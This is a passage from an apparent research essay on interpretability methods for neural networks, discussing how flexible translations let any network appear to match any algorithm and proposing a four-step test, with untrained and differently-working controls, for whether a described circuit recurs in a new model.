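for every intervention that the translation covers. The equation leaves open which translations to allow, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. When different inputs produce different internal states, a flexible enough translation can relabel each state with whatever value the algorithm needs. In one experiment, they matched randomly initialized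 language models to an algorithm for working out who receives an object, with 100 percent accuracy, although such models cannot do the task.

Allowing only linear translations prevents this trick, but the restriction relies on networks storing information linearly, which they don't always do. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalization and prediction are the best grounds for deciding which translations to accept. This seems right, because a translation that only relabels known states should fail on new ones.

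### A test on a new model

These studies suggest a way to check whether a circuit recurs without adjusting the description until it fits:

1. Write the description using models already studied. Fix its variables, the inputs it covers, the translations it allows and the score that would count as failure.
2. Locate the variables in a new model, preferably from another family, using one set of inputs.
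3. Predict the results of new interventions on other inputs. Some should produce a particular wrong answer, and others should change nothing.
4. Repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, on random parts of the same size, and on a network known to do the task differently. The description should fail on all three.

If several descriptions pass the test, the most detailed one is the most informative. For copying, a suitable description is that the model matches the current token against records of which token each token followed, because we can use this to predict how the output will change if someone edits a record. "The model copies" is too vague to predict the effect of such an edit, and "head 5 in layer 6 does the matching" may not apply to a model with different layers. A model that finds the token to copy by its position should fail the test, even if it copies perfectly.

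None of the three main studies runs the whole test. Makou and colleagues include the control with a known difference, but their language models all come from one family. Wilam predicts that if a third code model's concept fraction peaks in early layers, its circuits should also grow smoothly and share more neurons between Python and Rust. These predictions concern correlations between measurements, so researchers would still need to add predictions about interventions.
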